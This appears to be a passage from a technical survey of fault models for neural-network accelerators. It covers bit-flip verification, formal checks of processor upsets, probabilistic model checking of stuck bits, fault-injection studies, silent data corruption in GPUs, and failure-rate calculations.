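| ACAS Xu | 165 | 8.5% | 80.6% | 10.9% |
| Six small digit networks | 120 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Digit network, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 87.8% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| Digit network, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 82.2% | 2.8% | 15.0% |

The two larger digit networks did best, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more robust. The small networks don't consistently follow this pattern. A small network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on all 20 images, while one with five layers of 30 passed on all 20.

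The size of the input region also affected how often BFAVerifier timed out. For the two larger networks, the researchers let every pixel vary by up to 0, 2 or 4 units (probably levels of grey). All 88 timeouts occurred at the widest setting, where BFAVerifier timed out on 37% of the tasks. With no variation, it proved 239 of the 240 tasks and refuted the other.

The networks with 5,120 hidden neurons appear only in the speed comparison. The authors' copy of *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* explains that the tool could not fully verify any network with more than 100 neurons per layer within an hour. One task for a network with three layers of 512 neurons took about 14 hours.

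### Faults outside the proof

A proof from BFAVerifier covers bit flips in one stored parameter. It also covers a permanently stuck bit in the memory cell that holds the parameter, since the bit then has either its correct value or the flipped one. It doesn't generally cover a stuck bit in a systolic array's weight register, because that register holds several of the network's weights in turn. Allowing faults in two parameters would greatly increase the work. The digit network with three layers of 100 neurons has 109,700 parameters, which form about 6 billion pairs.

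The tool also assumes that the computing units do their arithmetic correctly and that all parameters are quantized. Many real networks keep some parameters, such as the constant terms, at high precision, and a proof restricted to quantized parameters would leave out these bits, which are the most dangerous. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in the image classifier ResNet18, a single random flip among the high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip among the quantized ones.

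*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) allows many weights to change at once, each within its own interval. For a fixed input, a layer's sums depend linearly on its weights, so each uncertain weight adds one direction in which the output can move. For example, if an activation of 3 is multiplied by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1, the sum can move by up to 0.3 either way. ModelStar follows the resulting set of outputs through the network. This set is exact if only one layer has uncertain weights and an over-approximation if several do. The method verified up to 60% more images than earlier methods.

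ModelStar suits small deviations, such as those in analog chips. A flipped sign bit moves an 8-bit weight by about half its range, and if every weight in a layer could vary that much, the intervals would probably be too wide for a proof. The general problem is also very hard in theory. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), proving a ReLU network safe when its parameters can vary within intervals is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers.

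### Upsets in a processor core

Worst-case proof can also cover the registers and control logic of a chip. Xue and Zwolinski (2024), in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Single Event Upsets in a RISC-V Core*, examined Ibex, an open-source processor core with 2,008 register bits. They added a gate in front of each register that could flip an incoming bit, and did not fix where or when the flip would occur. A commercial model checker, JasperGold, then searched for any combination of flip, instructions and data that would make the core misbehave. Xue and Zwolinski rejected PRISM, partly because it cannot produce counterexamples.

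The check for wrong results compared 15 signals in a faulty and a fault-free copy of the core and took about 11 days. The checks for six types of crash took about five days, and the check for one type of hang took about one day. The table gives the number of bits in each category for one example each of a wrong result, a crash and a hang.

| Failure | Proved impossible | Undetermined | Counterexample found |
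|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data written to memory | 81 | 419 | 1,508 |
| Crash from an illegal instruction | 1,908 | 0 | 100 |
| Hang while waiting for an interrupt | 1,998 | 0 | 10 |

The tool completely settled the narrow questions about crashes and this hang, but it left about a fifth of the bits undetermined for wrong data. Xue and Zwolinski consider this acceptable in many cases, because the tool had searched for a failure and found none within its limits. A designer who needs a guarantee would have to treat these bits as vulnerable.

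Even the tool's proof that 81 bits are safe depends partly on an assumption. Xue and Zwolinski left the memories out of the model to keep it manageable and assumed that any fault reaching them would be corrected there. Of the 81 bits, 64 belong to two registers that hold memory addresses. The core never uses the last two bits of either register, but a flip in any of the other 60 could make it fetch the wrong instruction. That leaves only 21 bits that are safe without the assumption.

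### Possible failures and likely failures

Each of the 1,508 counterexamples shows only that a flip in a particular bit could write wrong data to memory at some moment, in some program. The model checker could use any valid instructions and data, including programs that nobody would run, so the counterexamples do not mean that 75% of upsets would write wrong data to memory.

Some counterexamples can't occur in practice. *OpenSEA* (Klampfl, Könighofer and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that sorts a circuit's latches, which store one bit each, into vulnerable and protected ones. In one IBM circuit, it reported 52 vulnerable latches that IBM's own tool had classed as protected. The researchers discarded 31 of these because the failure required a check bit that didn't match its data. A neighbouring circuit generates this bit, but the tool had let it take any value.

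The ACAS Xu results show how different the worst case and the average can be. For one safety property, BFAVerifier refuted all 24 tasks, yet on average it had proved 99.8% of the parameters safe. A randomly chosen parameter would therefore have at most a 0.2% chance of being one where a fault could violate the property. This figure is more informative for random soft errors than for attacks, because an attacker would deliberately target one of those parameters.

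### Removing harmless faults from a probabilistic analysis

Lists of harmless faults can make a probabilistic analysis much smaller. The overall probability of an error after a fault is

P(error) = sum of P(f) · P(error | f) over all faults f

where P(f) is the probability that the fault is f. Every fault that is proved harmless contributes 0, so the analysis can skip it. In the 4×4 array of Kundu and colleagues, for instance, half of the 128 possible stuck-at faults in the weight registers agree with the stored weights. A designer who knows the weights can remove these 64 faults from the full list of 704 without running PRISM.

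The list also gives an upper bound on the error probability without assuming anything about the inputs. If upsets are equally likely in all 2,008 bits of the Ibex core, at most 5% of them (100/2,008) can cause a crash from an illegal instruction. For wrong data written to memory, the same calculation gives a bound of 96%, which is of little use. Klampfl and colleagues describe earlier work that calculates the share of protected components in this way, with upper and lower bounds to allow for unresolved cases.

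Such proofs also reduce the number of fault-injection runs needed. Suppose that all faults are equally likely and 99% are proved harmless. Testing 9,604 random cases from the remaining 1% gives the error rate for that group to within one percentage point, and the overall rate to within 0.01 percentage points. Sampling from all the faults would take about 3.8 million runs to estimate the overall rate as precisely, even if the researchers knew in advance that it was at most 1%.

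The proof and the probability must refer to the same kind of error. BFAVerifier proves that the predicted class stays the same, but the 2020 model counts any output mismatch, so it may count a fault as an error even when the predicted class is unchanged.

They must also refer to the same inputs. If a proof covers a region that contains 90% of the inputs in actual use, the error probability is at most 10%, and only the remaining inputs need further analysis. A small region around one image contains almost none of the inputs that a digit-recognition network will receive. The ACAS Xu regions are more useful because they describe whole situations, such as an aircraft approaching from directly ahead. Engineers could estimate from flight data how often these situations occur.

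## Which errors and which inputs the probability counts

In Kundu and colleagues' 2020 model, only the inputs are random. The answer to P=?[F "error"] is therefore the probability-weighted share of inputs for which the faulty and fault-free outputs differ. This share depends on what the user counts as an error and on the probability the user assigns to each input.

### A weighted count of inputs

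A short program can compute the same number without a model checker:

1. It starts with a total of 0.
2. It takes one combination of input values and calculates the outputs of both arrays.
3. If the outputs differ, it adds the probability of that combination to the total.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried every combination.

For the 4×4 array with five layers, the loop covers 65,536 combinations and needs about 10 million multiplications. An ordinary computer can do that in under a second.

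The equivalence also holds for many other models. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, prove that a reachability probability equals a weighted model count if the Markov chain has no cycles (apart from states that loop to themselves) and no path carries contradictory labels. In weighted model counting, each variable in a logical formula has one weight for being true and another for being false. The weight of an assignment is the product of its variables' weights, and the count is the sum of the weights of all assignments that satisfy the formula. For example, if c is true with probability 0.5 and s with probability 0.3, three assignments satisfy "c or not s". Their weights are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, so the count is 0.85. For a faulty accelerator, the variables are the input bits, and the formula is true when the outputs differ.

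The 2020 model meets the condition on cycles because its full state includes the current layer. Its five-state outline goes back and forth between s₁ and s₂, but no full state recurs before the end.

Salmani and Derkinderen write that model checking, unlike weighted model counting, handles cycles, choices without fixed probabilities, and questions about the order of events. The 2020 model uses none of these features. These features would be useful for an accelerator that detects soft errors and starts again, like the four-state example with the checking circuit. According to earlier experiments that Salmani and Derkinderen cite, weighted model counting can be significantly faster for simple queries on some very large models without cycles.

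### One fault, several probabilities

A small classifier shows how much the definition of an error matters. It has two inputs, a and b, each from 0 to 3. Score A is 2a + b and score B is a + 2b. The hardware divides both scores by four and rounds down, and the classifier picks the class with the higher result, or A if they tie. The lowest bit of the weight 2 in score A is stuck at 1, so the faulty hardware calculates score A as 3a + b.

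The raw scores differ for the 12 of 16 input pairs in which a is not 0. After rounding, the outputs differ for six pairs: (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The class changes only for (2, 3). For that pair, the correct scores are 7 for A and 8 for B, which round to 1 and 2, so B wins. The fault raises A's score to 9, which rounds to 2, and A wins the tie.

The table gives the probability of each event for three input distributions. In the second, each input is independently 0 with probability 0.7, and 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.1 each. In the third, each input has these probabilities, but a and b are always equal.

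| Event | All pairs equally likely | Mostly zeros, independent | Mostly zeros, always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores differ | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rounded outputs differ | 0.375 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Class changes | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the second column of figures, the pair (3, 0) contributes 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the probability that the rounded outputs differ, and the other five pairs contribute 0.01 each. The raw scores differ 12 times as often as the class changes when all pairs are equally likely, and 30 times as often when the inputs are independent and mostly zero, so no fixed factor converts one probability into the other.

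The last column shows the effect of correlation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but the 2020 model cannot represent this because it treats inputs as independent. In the example, correlation makes an output mismatch more likely and a class change impossible.

Output mismatches may also fail to show which fault is worse. Suppose the stuck bit is instead in the weight 2 of score B, so that B becomes a + 3b. The rounded outputs again differ for six of the 16 pairs, but the class now changes for four of them: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A designer who compared only mismatches would consider the two faults equally serious. If the inputs are always equal to each other and mostly zero, the fault in B changes the class with probability 0.30, while the fault in A never changes it.

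The classifier picks the class from the outputs, so a fault can change the class only if it changes the outputs. The probability of a mismatch is therefore always an upper bound on the probability of a misclassification. If the mismatch probability is zero, the fault cannot change the class for any input with positive probability.

### The check on handwritten digits

Kundu and colleagues call the result of their query a probability of misclassification in their introduction and conclusion, but their error state means only that the outputs are unequal. To validate the model, they simulated a separate network in the software library Keras. They trained it on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then put stuck bits into its weights.

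Without faults, the network classified 97.72% of images correctly. With the seventh bit stuck, its average accuracy fell to 10.15% for stuck-at-0 faults and 11.13% for stuck-at-1 faults. Since there are ten digits, a network that gave the same answer every time would do about as well. On average, stuck-at-0 faults must have changed the predicted class of at least 87.57% of the images, because accuracy fell by that many percentage points.

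The simulation supports the finding that faults in higher bits do more damage, but it doesn't test the probabilities that PRISM computed, such as 0.125. The formal model had random 4-bit weights and compared outputs over all input combinations, while the simulation used a trained network with at least seven bit positions and measured accuracy on images. The trend is also weak evidence for this particular model, since each higher bit doubles the error in the weight and almost any model of a stuck weight bit would predict it.

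The evidence for the other two findings is weaker still. Kundu and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the number of faulty layers increased, but the formal model varied the total number of layers. They could not test the effect of the faulty cell's row, because Keras gives no access to the running sums inside the array. They argue that a multiplier fault can be translated into a weight fault, but their equations make this doubtful. A stuck weight bit causes an error proportional to the activation, whereas a multiplier bit stuck at 1 adds a fixed value several times through the leaking effect.

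### Counting wrong numbers and wrong classes separately

Jonckers and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same fault-injection runs. They first ran each image through a simulated systolic array without a fault. In each further run, they flipped one bit of a random register in a random clock cycle and compared the result with the fault-free one. They recorded whether the fault had no effect, changed the output numbers but not the class, or changed the class. The last two outcomes are both output mismatches as defined in the 2020 model.

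The table shows how often a flipped bit changed the class in the most vulnerable register.

| Network and images | Accuracy without faults | Highest probability of a class change |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, MNIST | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 70.8% | up to 30% |

The probability of a class change was one-tenth as high in the second network as in the first, while the probability of a purely numerical error was only slightly lower. Counting output mismatches would not have shown most of this difference.

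Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Flips in the registers used for pooling also caused many more numerical errors than class changes. In LeNet on MNIST with a 2×2 array, almost 18% of these flips caused a numerical error, but hardly any changed the class. The registers hold only 8 bits, which limits the size of the error, and LeNet uses pooling only in its early layers. The 32-bit registers for running sums were the most vulnerable, because a flip in a high bit can produce a huge error. The final accumulators are also exposed to faults for longer while they add up partial results.

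Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's robustness on MNIST to greater redundancy. They think its vulnerability on CIFAR-10 probably comes from lower accuracy, because a less certain network has a smaller gap between its two highest scores, so a smaller error can reverse their order. This is plausible, and the two-input example behaves the same way when the scores are tied. But the images and the network's input layer changed along with the accuracy, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Training the same network to different levels of accuracy on the same images would test this explanation better.

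The group's earlier study, *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024), measured sensitivity independently of any network. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study used constrained random inputs and recorded how often errors spread and how large they became. Such results help a hardware designer who does not know which network the chip will run. The 2020 model, with its random weights, serves a similar purpose, but neither can predict class changes in a particular trained network.

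Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that the studies by Jonckers and colleagues leave out hangs and crashes, which produce no answer. The 2020 model leaves them out too, because its computation always finishes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues examined an accelerator that selects collision data in real time for the Belle II particle physics experiment, where a stalled pipeline matters more than a slightly wrong number. They counted only deadlocks, timeouts and unreadable output packets. Random inputs were adequate for this, because such failures come from faults in control signals rather than from the data.

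The estimated time to failure still depended on where they looked for a failure. When they injected faults into the preprocessing stage at a deliberately high rate, the existing checks gave a mean time to failure of 142 microseconds. Monitoring the connections between stages reduced the estimate to 30.3 microseconds, because it detected stalls long before they showed up at the output.

### Faults that leave the accuracy acceptable

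A manufacturer may be willing to sell a defective chip if it makes only a few wrong classifications. In *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues call a fault functionally critical if it lowers accuracy below a chosen threshold, and benign otherwise. They simulated a 128×128 systolic array running a version of LeNet on 100 MNIST images. The faults were stuck bits on the connections into and inside single MAC units.

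More than 93% of these faults were benign. For the 32-bit version, the accuracy threshold was 95% and the accuracy without faults was 99%, so a fault that caused four more mistakes in 100 images still counted as benign. The next table shows the average percentage of critical faults in the 32-bit units.

| Location of the stuck bit | Stuck at 0 | Stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First multiplier input | 0% | 0.07% |
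| Second multiplier input | 0% | 0% |
| Incoming running sum | 11.06% | 24.37% |
| Product | 2.05% | 15.10% |

The eight figures average 6.6%, which agrees with the overall result. Faults in the running sum are the most dangerous because they affect everything the column has added up so far.

The multiplier inputs are floating-point numbers, and setting the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the LeNet study by Ruospo and colleagues, all the harmful faults were in exponent bits of the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues nevertheless found exponent faults at both multiplier inputs benign. They attribute the harmless faults at these inputs to trained weights being close to zero, so that a single stuck bit changes them only slightly, but this doesn't account for the exponent faults. This part of the 93% needs confirmation on another simulator.

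Faults at the logic gates inside a MAC unit are harmless somewhat less often. Chaudhuri, Talukdar and Chakrabarty report in *Machine Learning for Testing Machine-Learning Hardware* that over 85% of these faults are potentially benign in 32-bit units and close to 80% in 16-bit units. Simulating the faults at 100 locations took 58 hours with 45 parallel processes.

To save time, Chaudhuri and colleagues test groups of gates together. If accuracy stays acceptable both when all the group's outputs are stuck at 0 and when all are stuck at 1, they treat every combination of errors in the group as benign. They marked more than 60% of the locations in a 32-bit adder as benign this way.

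The rule is stated as a theorem, but its proof measures a fault by a weighted count of wrong bits, which does not determine whether the predicted class changes. Suppose the same gate helps calculate two competing scores, one after the other, and its correct output is 0 both times. Holding it at 0 changes nothing, and holding it at 1 raises both scores equally, so neither fault changes the class. An error that sets the gate to 1 only during the second calculation raises only the second score and may change the class. The rule is useful for selecting faults for further testing, but it does not prove them harmless.

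Whether a fault is critical also depends on the system around the network. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a self-driving car that classifies an object from 70 or 150 camera frames and accepts a class if at least 50% or 70% of the frames agree. If each frame is correct with probability p, the probability of a correct decision from K frames with a required share D is

sum of C(K, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ over all i from D·K (rounded up) to K

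where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of K. At p = 0.8, the result is close to 1 in all four cases, so they set 80% as the lowest acceptable accuracy for a single frame.

This formula assumes that errors in different frames are independent. That is unlikely for a permanent fault, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and the same stuck bit affects each of them. In the extreme case, the network is either right in every frame of an object or wrong in every frame, so the car misjudges 20% of the objects however many frames it uses.

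### Restating the query

Making PRISM count class changes takes only a new label. In PRISM, a label is a name for any condition on the variables. Let qA and qB be the rounded scores of the fault-free array in the two-input example, fA and fB those of the faulty array, and *done* a variable that is true at the end. The definition is then

`label "class_changed" = done & !((qA>=qB) <=> (fA>=fB));`

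and the query becomes P=?[F "class_changed"]. The symbol <=> means "if and only if", so the label applies when one array picks A and the other picks B. A network with ten classes needs more comparisons and a rule for ties.

The user also has to decide whether the network picks the class before or after rounding the scores. If the hardware in the example compared the raw scores, the fault in A would change the class for two of the 16 pairs instead of one, because rounding hides the change for (1, 2). Comparing raw scores in the 4×4 array would mean keeping 10-bit sums at the end instead of 4-bit outputs, which can make PRISM's decision diagrams larger. Measuring accuracy would require adding the correct class for each input to the model, not just defining a new label.

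Measured input distributions are harder to include. The 2020 model accepts a separate distribution for each input, but it chooses all the inputs in one step. With four 4-bit inputs, that step can have up to 65,536 different probabilities, instead of one for uniform inputs. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is a problem for PRISM. In its example, workers go on strike with a different probability at each factory. With ten factories, the decision diagram for the transitions has 1.9 million nodes, because it needs a separate end node for every distinct probability.

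Choosing the inputs one after another would avoid most of this without changing the answer, since each step would have only 16 probabilities, or 64 in all. Rubicon, a tool by Holtzen and colleagues, goes further by translating PRISM models into weighted counts and keeping the individual probabilities separate. It handled factory models with an order of magnitude more states.

Correlated inputs need more data as well as a different model. Four independent 4-bit inputs require 60 measured probabilities, 15 for each input, because the probability of the sixteenth value follows from the other fifteen. If each input may depend on the one before it, the number rises to 735. If the four inputs may depend on each other in any way, it rises to 65,535.

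The alternative is to use recorded inputs directly, with each one as a possible initial state. The ordinary query is of little use here. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, it returns the range of results over all initial states, and that is simply 0 to 1 if some inputs fail and others do not. The query

`filter(avg, P=? [ F "error" ], "init")`

tells PRISM to return the average instead, which is the share of recorded inputs that fail. It gives each initial state equal weight, so an input that occurs several times in the recording would count only once unless the model numbers the records.

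This version keeps all the correlations, but it amounts to simulating the faulty accelerator on every recorded input. The resulting probability is exact for those inputs and, as in fault injection, an estimate with a margin of error for any others.

### From a known defect to an overall risk

All these probabilities assume that the fault is present. A designer needs such conditional probabilities to decide whether to use a chip in which a factory test has found a defect. The risk for an untested chip also depends on how likely the defect is. If one chip in 1,000 has the stuck bit from the example and all input pairs are equally likely, the probability that a random chip misclassifies a random input because of this fault is 0.001 × 0.0625 = 0.0000625.

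This unconditional figure, 0.0000625, averages over two very different groups of chips. Of 1,000 chips, 999 never make the mistake, and one makes it on about one in 16 inputs. Over 100 independent inputs, the defective chip fails at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so about 0.1% of all chips fail at least once. Treating 0.0000625 as an independent risk for each input would give 0.62%, about six times too high. For a permanent fault, the probability of failure over repeated runs has to be calculated for each group before averaging over chips.

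For soft errors, the probability of a fault becomes a rate. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives a formula for the failure rate of a memory buffer:

failure rate = number of bits × soft errors per bit and hour × P(failure | soft error) × N

A flipped bit can spoil every run until the hardware reloads the buffer, so N is the expected number of runs before a reload. Suppose a 2-megabit buffer has 500 soft errors per megabit in a billion hours, and 1% of them would cause a failure in a given run. If the hardware reloads the buffer for every run, the result is 10 failures per billion hours. If the contents stay for 20 runs, the result is 200.

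Safety limits usually apply to unconditional rates like these. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) starts from a limit of 10 failures per billion hours for all the chips in a self-driving car's critical system and assigns the smallest version of the accelerator 0.12 of these, in proportion to its area. For image classification, it counts a failure only when the top class changes. At 0.3 milliseconds per run, 0.12 failures per billion hours corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁷ failures per run. (The study itself gives 10⁻¹⁶, which would fit a run of 3 milliseconds.)

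An accelerator with a known permanent defect could meet a limit of this size only if the defect were masked for practically every input. In the 4×4 model with uniform inputs, the smallest error probability above zero is 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the error probability would have to be exactly zero to meet the limit.

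## Whether the modelled faults match real ones

Kundu and colleagues' 2020 model has one permanently stuck bit in one MAC unit and no other faults. In real hardware, a single broken gate can change many bits of a result, radiation can flip bits in memory or control logic, and some defects appear only at certain voltages or temperatures.

### One stuck gate, several wrong bits

A stuck-at fault can affect a wire inside an adder or multiplier, not just a register bit, and may then change several bits of the result. For example, adding 7 (0111) and 1 (0001) produces a carry out of the lowest position. If that carry is stuck at 0, the adder outputs 6 (0110) instead of 8 (1000), so three bits are wrong. The error is −2, and its magnitude is a power of two, as in the 2020 equations. However, this error occurs whenever the lowest bits of both inputs are 1, whereas the error in the 2020 equations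 depends on a bit of the result.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, measured such effects in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most large neural networks. They placed single stuck-at faults in the gate netlist of an Nvidia data-centre GPU and ran 63 small test programs. About 28,000 runs hung or hit an error that the hardware detected but could not correct. Another 25,000 finished with wrong results and no warning, which is called silent data corruption.

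About 51% of the wrong values were zeros, and 1% were infinities or the code for "not a number". The other 48% looked like ordinary numbers with some bits flipped. In every part of the chip, fewer than 40% of these had just one wrong bit. Low bits flipped more often than high ones, so a designer who assumes that every bit is equally likely to flip may overestimate how often the most harmful errors occur.

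The zeros came mainly from control faults that cancelled an operation. The output memory was all zeros at the start of each test, so a skipped write left a zero. In a real program, a skipped write would leave whatever the memory held before.

Tung and colleagues used stuck-at faults because commercial simulators generally don't support more realistic defects. They argue that other local defects spread along the same paths and so produce similar patterns of errors. This argument is reasonable for the patterns, but it doesn't show how often each kind of defect occurs. They also discarded fault locations that a test program could not reach (78% of locations in one case), so their counts are not probabilities for a random defect.

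### Faults in control logic and memory

In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) studied transient faults in an accelerator for satellites. They compared the unprotected original, NEureka, with a version that can check its own results. In each scenario, they ran one convolutional layer 100,000 times, each time injecting one fault at a random moment and a random place in the gate netlist. Each fault was either a flipped bit in a storage element or a one-cycle pulse in the logic between storage elements.

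The unprotected accelerator wrote wrong results to memory in 6.5% to 7.6% of the runs, with a sampling error of less than 0.2 percentage points. The 7.6% was for the 3×3 convolution, which keeps more of the arithmetic units busy. These are output mismatches after one layer, so the share of faults that would change a network's predicted class is probably lower.

Another 100,000 injections targeted only the controller, which directs the order of operations. When these faults had a visible effect, it was usually a wrong result rather than a hang. Tedeschi and colleagues explain that a flipped bit in a counter, for instance, can make the accelerator exit a loop early and skip the remaining operations. The accelerator still finishes normally, so a timer meant to detect hangs would not go off.

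In the two-layer network on the 2×2 array, inputs 1 and 2 produce activations of 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0 and 1 in the second. If a flipped counter bit makes the accelerator skip the second layer, it outputs 1 and 1 instead. No weight, product or running sum is wrong, so none of the 2020 error terms describes this fault. A Markov model could include it with a new transition that changes the layer number, since the current layer is already part of the state.

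Control faults can also spread widely. In the GPU simulations, they often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the chip's two processor blocks. Each fault in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values, but those units contain most of the faults because they take up most of the chip.

In its self-checking mode, Safe-NEureka runs the same computation on both halves of its array, one cycle apart, and compares the results. If they differ, it repeats that part of the computation. A majority vote among three copies of the controller sets each control signal. Wrong results fell to between 0.20% and 0.25% of runs, but throughput fell by 48%. The retry works because a transient fault is gone the second time. A stuck bit in one half would cause the same mismatch again, and the accelerator would keep repeating the computation.

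Memories and connections between chips fail too, but they usually have error-checking circuits. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of Nvidia chips in the Delta supercomputer, reports that about 99% of the logged errors not caused by users' programs were memory errors, memory-management errors, faulty links between GPUs or timeouts of a control processor. Such a log contains only detected errors, so it cannot show how often the arithmetic was silently wrong.

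### Several faults at once

Zhang and colleagues' 2018 simulations included several faulty MAC units at once, but the 2020 model allows only one. The probabilities for single faults are not enough to predict the effect of two. Suppose a column receives two activations, a and b, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One stuck bit makes the first weight too large by 1, which adds a to the sum. Another makes the second weight too small by 1, which subtracts b. Each fault alone changes the sum with probability 12/16. Together they change it only when a and b differ, which also has probability 12/16. If both faults made their weights too large, the probability would be 15/16.

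The 704 single faults in the 4×4 array can combine into 247,104 pairs, and a designer would also need to know how likely each pair is. Faults often have a common cause, so multiplying the probabilities of single faults can give a badly wrong estimate. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive formulas for networks whose stored bits flip independently. They say this assumption best suits isolated memory upsets, or chips laid out so that physically neighbouring bits belong to different numbers. A failed word line, the wire that selects a row of memory cells, breaks the assumption because it can corrupt many bits together. Tedeschi and colleagues write that upsets that flip several bits at once become more common as transistors shrink.

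### Upsets that last

The effect of a soft error can outlast a single inference (one run of the network on an input). In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) disturbed a small USB accelerator with electromagnetic pulses while it ran three image classifiers. At one sensitive spot, 18% to 31% of the pulses, depending on the network and the timing, cut accuracy to below 5%, where it stayed until the researchers reloaded the model. The device kept returning answers as usual during that time.

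Pulses had the same effect when the device was idle with a model already loaded, so checking the model only at loading time would miss this kind of corruption. The pulses that caused wrong answers clustered in two regions near the sides of the chip, while pulses at the centre mostly caused hangs. Kučerák and colleagues suspect that control circuits lie at the centre, but Intel has not published the layout. They also could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted weights, instructions or settings.

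The percentages come from one device and a spot chosen for its sensitivity, so they are not failure rates for normal use. With the device idle, a scan of 2,750 random positions produced only three clear collapses. The persistence is more relevant to a fault model. The 2020 equations could describe the errors that a corrupted weight causes until the next reload, but the model has no transition for when a fault appears or is removed.

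### Defects that come and go

Some permanent defects cause errors only under certain conditions. In a transition fault, a signal changes too slowly and misses the clock edge. A bit stuck at 0 is wrong whenever it should be 1, which is half the time for random bits. A bit that is slow to rise is wrong only when it should change from 0 to 1, which is a quarter of the time if successive bits are also independent. The Markov state must then include the bit's previous value, and the order of the inputs matters. The fault may also disappear when the voltage or temperature changes, because both affect signal speed.

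*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) describes test programs for the NVDLA accelerator that detected over 99.9% of stuck-at faults and over 99% of transition faults in simulation. Random test programs detected less than 80%.

Chips in data centres nevertheless contain many defects that factory tests missed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million of Google's compute chips turn out to be defective during their lifetime, against an industry target of at most 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms.

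Among machine learning accelerators already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. A stuck bit with an error probability of 0.125, like the example in the 2020 paper, would cause a wrong output about once every eight inferences. Factory tests easily find such a defect, so the chips that pass tend to have faults that cause errors only with rare inputs or conditions. The 2020 model is therefore better suited to a defect that a test has located than to an undetected one in a data centre.

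*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Many of the faults appeared only after ageing. Standard test programs missed over 60% of the defective devices, so the researchers repeated the failed training run with the same inputs. The faults also depended strongly on the data, and a few inputs may cause nearly all the errors. A uniform distribution over inputs is therefore a poor choice for modelling such defects.

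### Known failure rates

Two figures from large training runs give failure rates for whole groups of GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta counted six incidents in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*. That is about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

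Google's figures give a rate of similar magnitude. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and produces a wrong output every 1,090 hours, the average is one wrong output per 1.09 million chip-hours. The agreement is only rough, because this calculation uses a median in place of a mean and counts wrong outputs instead of incidents. All three figures also leave out undetected errors.

The errors are unevenly distributed across chips, which the average does not show. The 18 incidents involved only 13 faulty GPUs, and Mitra and colleagues confirm that defective chips err repeatedly. Radiation upsets are spread more evenly across chips, but their rate depends on the environment. Tedeschi and colleagues cite 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day in low Earth orbit, 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ in geostationary orbit when the sun is quiet, and up to 10⁻² in the same orbit during extreme solar events. For a memory of a million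 bits, these rates mean one upset every 2,000 days, one every 215 days, and up to 10,000 a day.

Published bit-flip rates at ground level also need care. In *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019) give a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a memory bit flips in one nanosecond, and conclude that a network with 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month. With 32 bits per parameter, however, their rate gives 1.1 expected flips in a month and a 67% chance of at least one. A 10% chance would require a rate about ten times lower, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

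### A chain with upsets and repair

A model of upsets that occur, persist and disappear needs loops, which the 2020 model lacks. The smallest useful chain has three states, and each step is one inference:

- *clean*: an upset occurs with probability 10⁻⁶, which leads to *upset*. Otherwise the accelerator stays *clean*.
- *upset*: the inference gives a wrong output with probability 0.375, which leads to *error*. If the output is correct, repair follows with probability 0.1. The chain therefore returns to *clean* with probability 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.0625 and stays in *upset* with probability 0.5625.
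- *error*: the chain stays where it is.

The 0.375 is the probability of an output mismatch in the two-input classifier when all input pairs are equally likely. The upset probability is set high to keep the numbers readable. At that probability and 1,000 inferences per second, an upset would occur about every 17 minutes.

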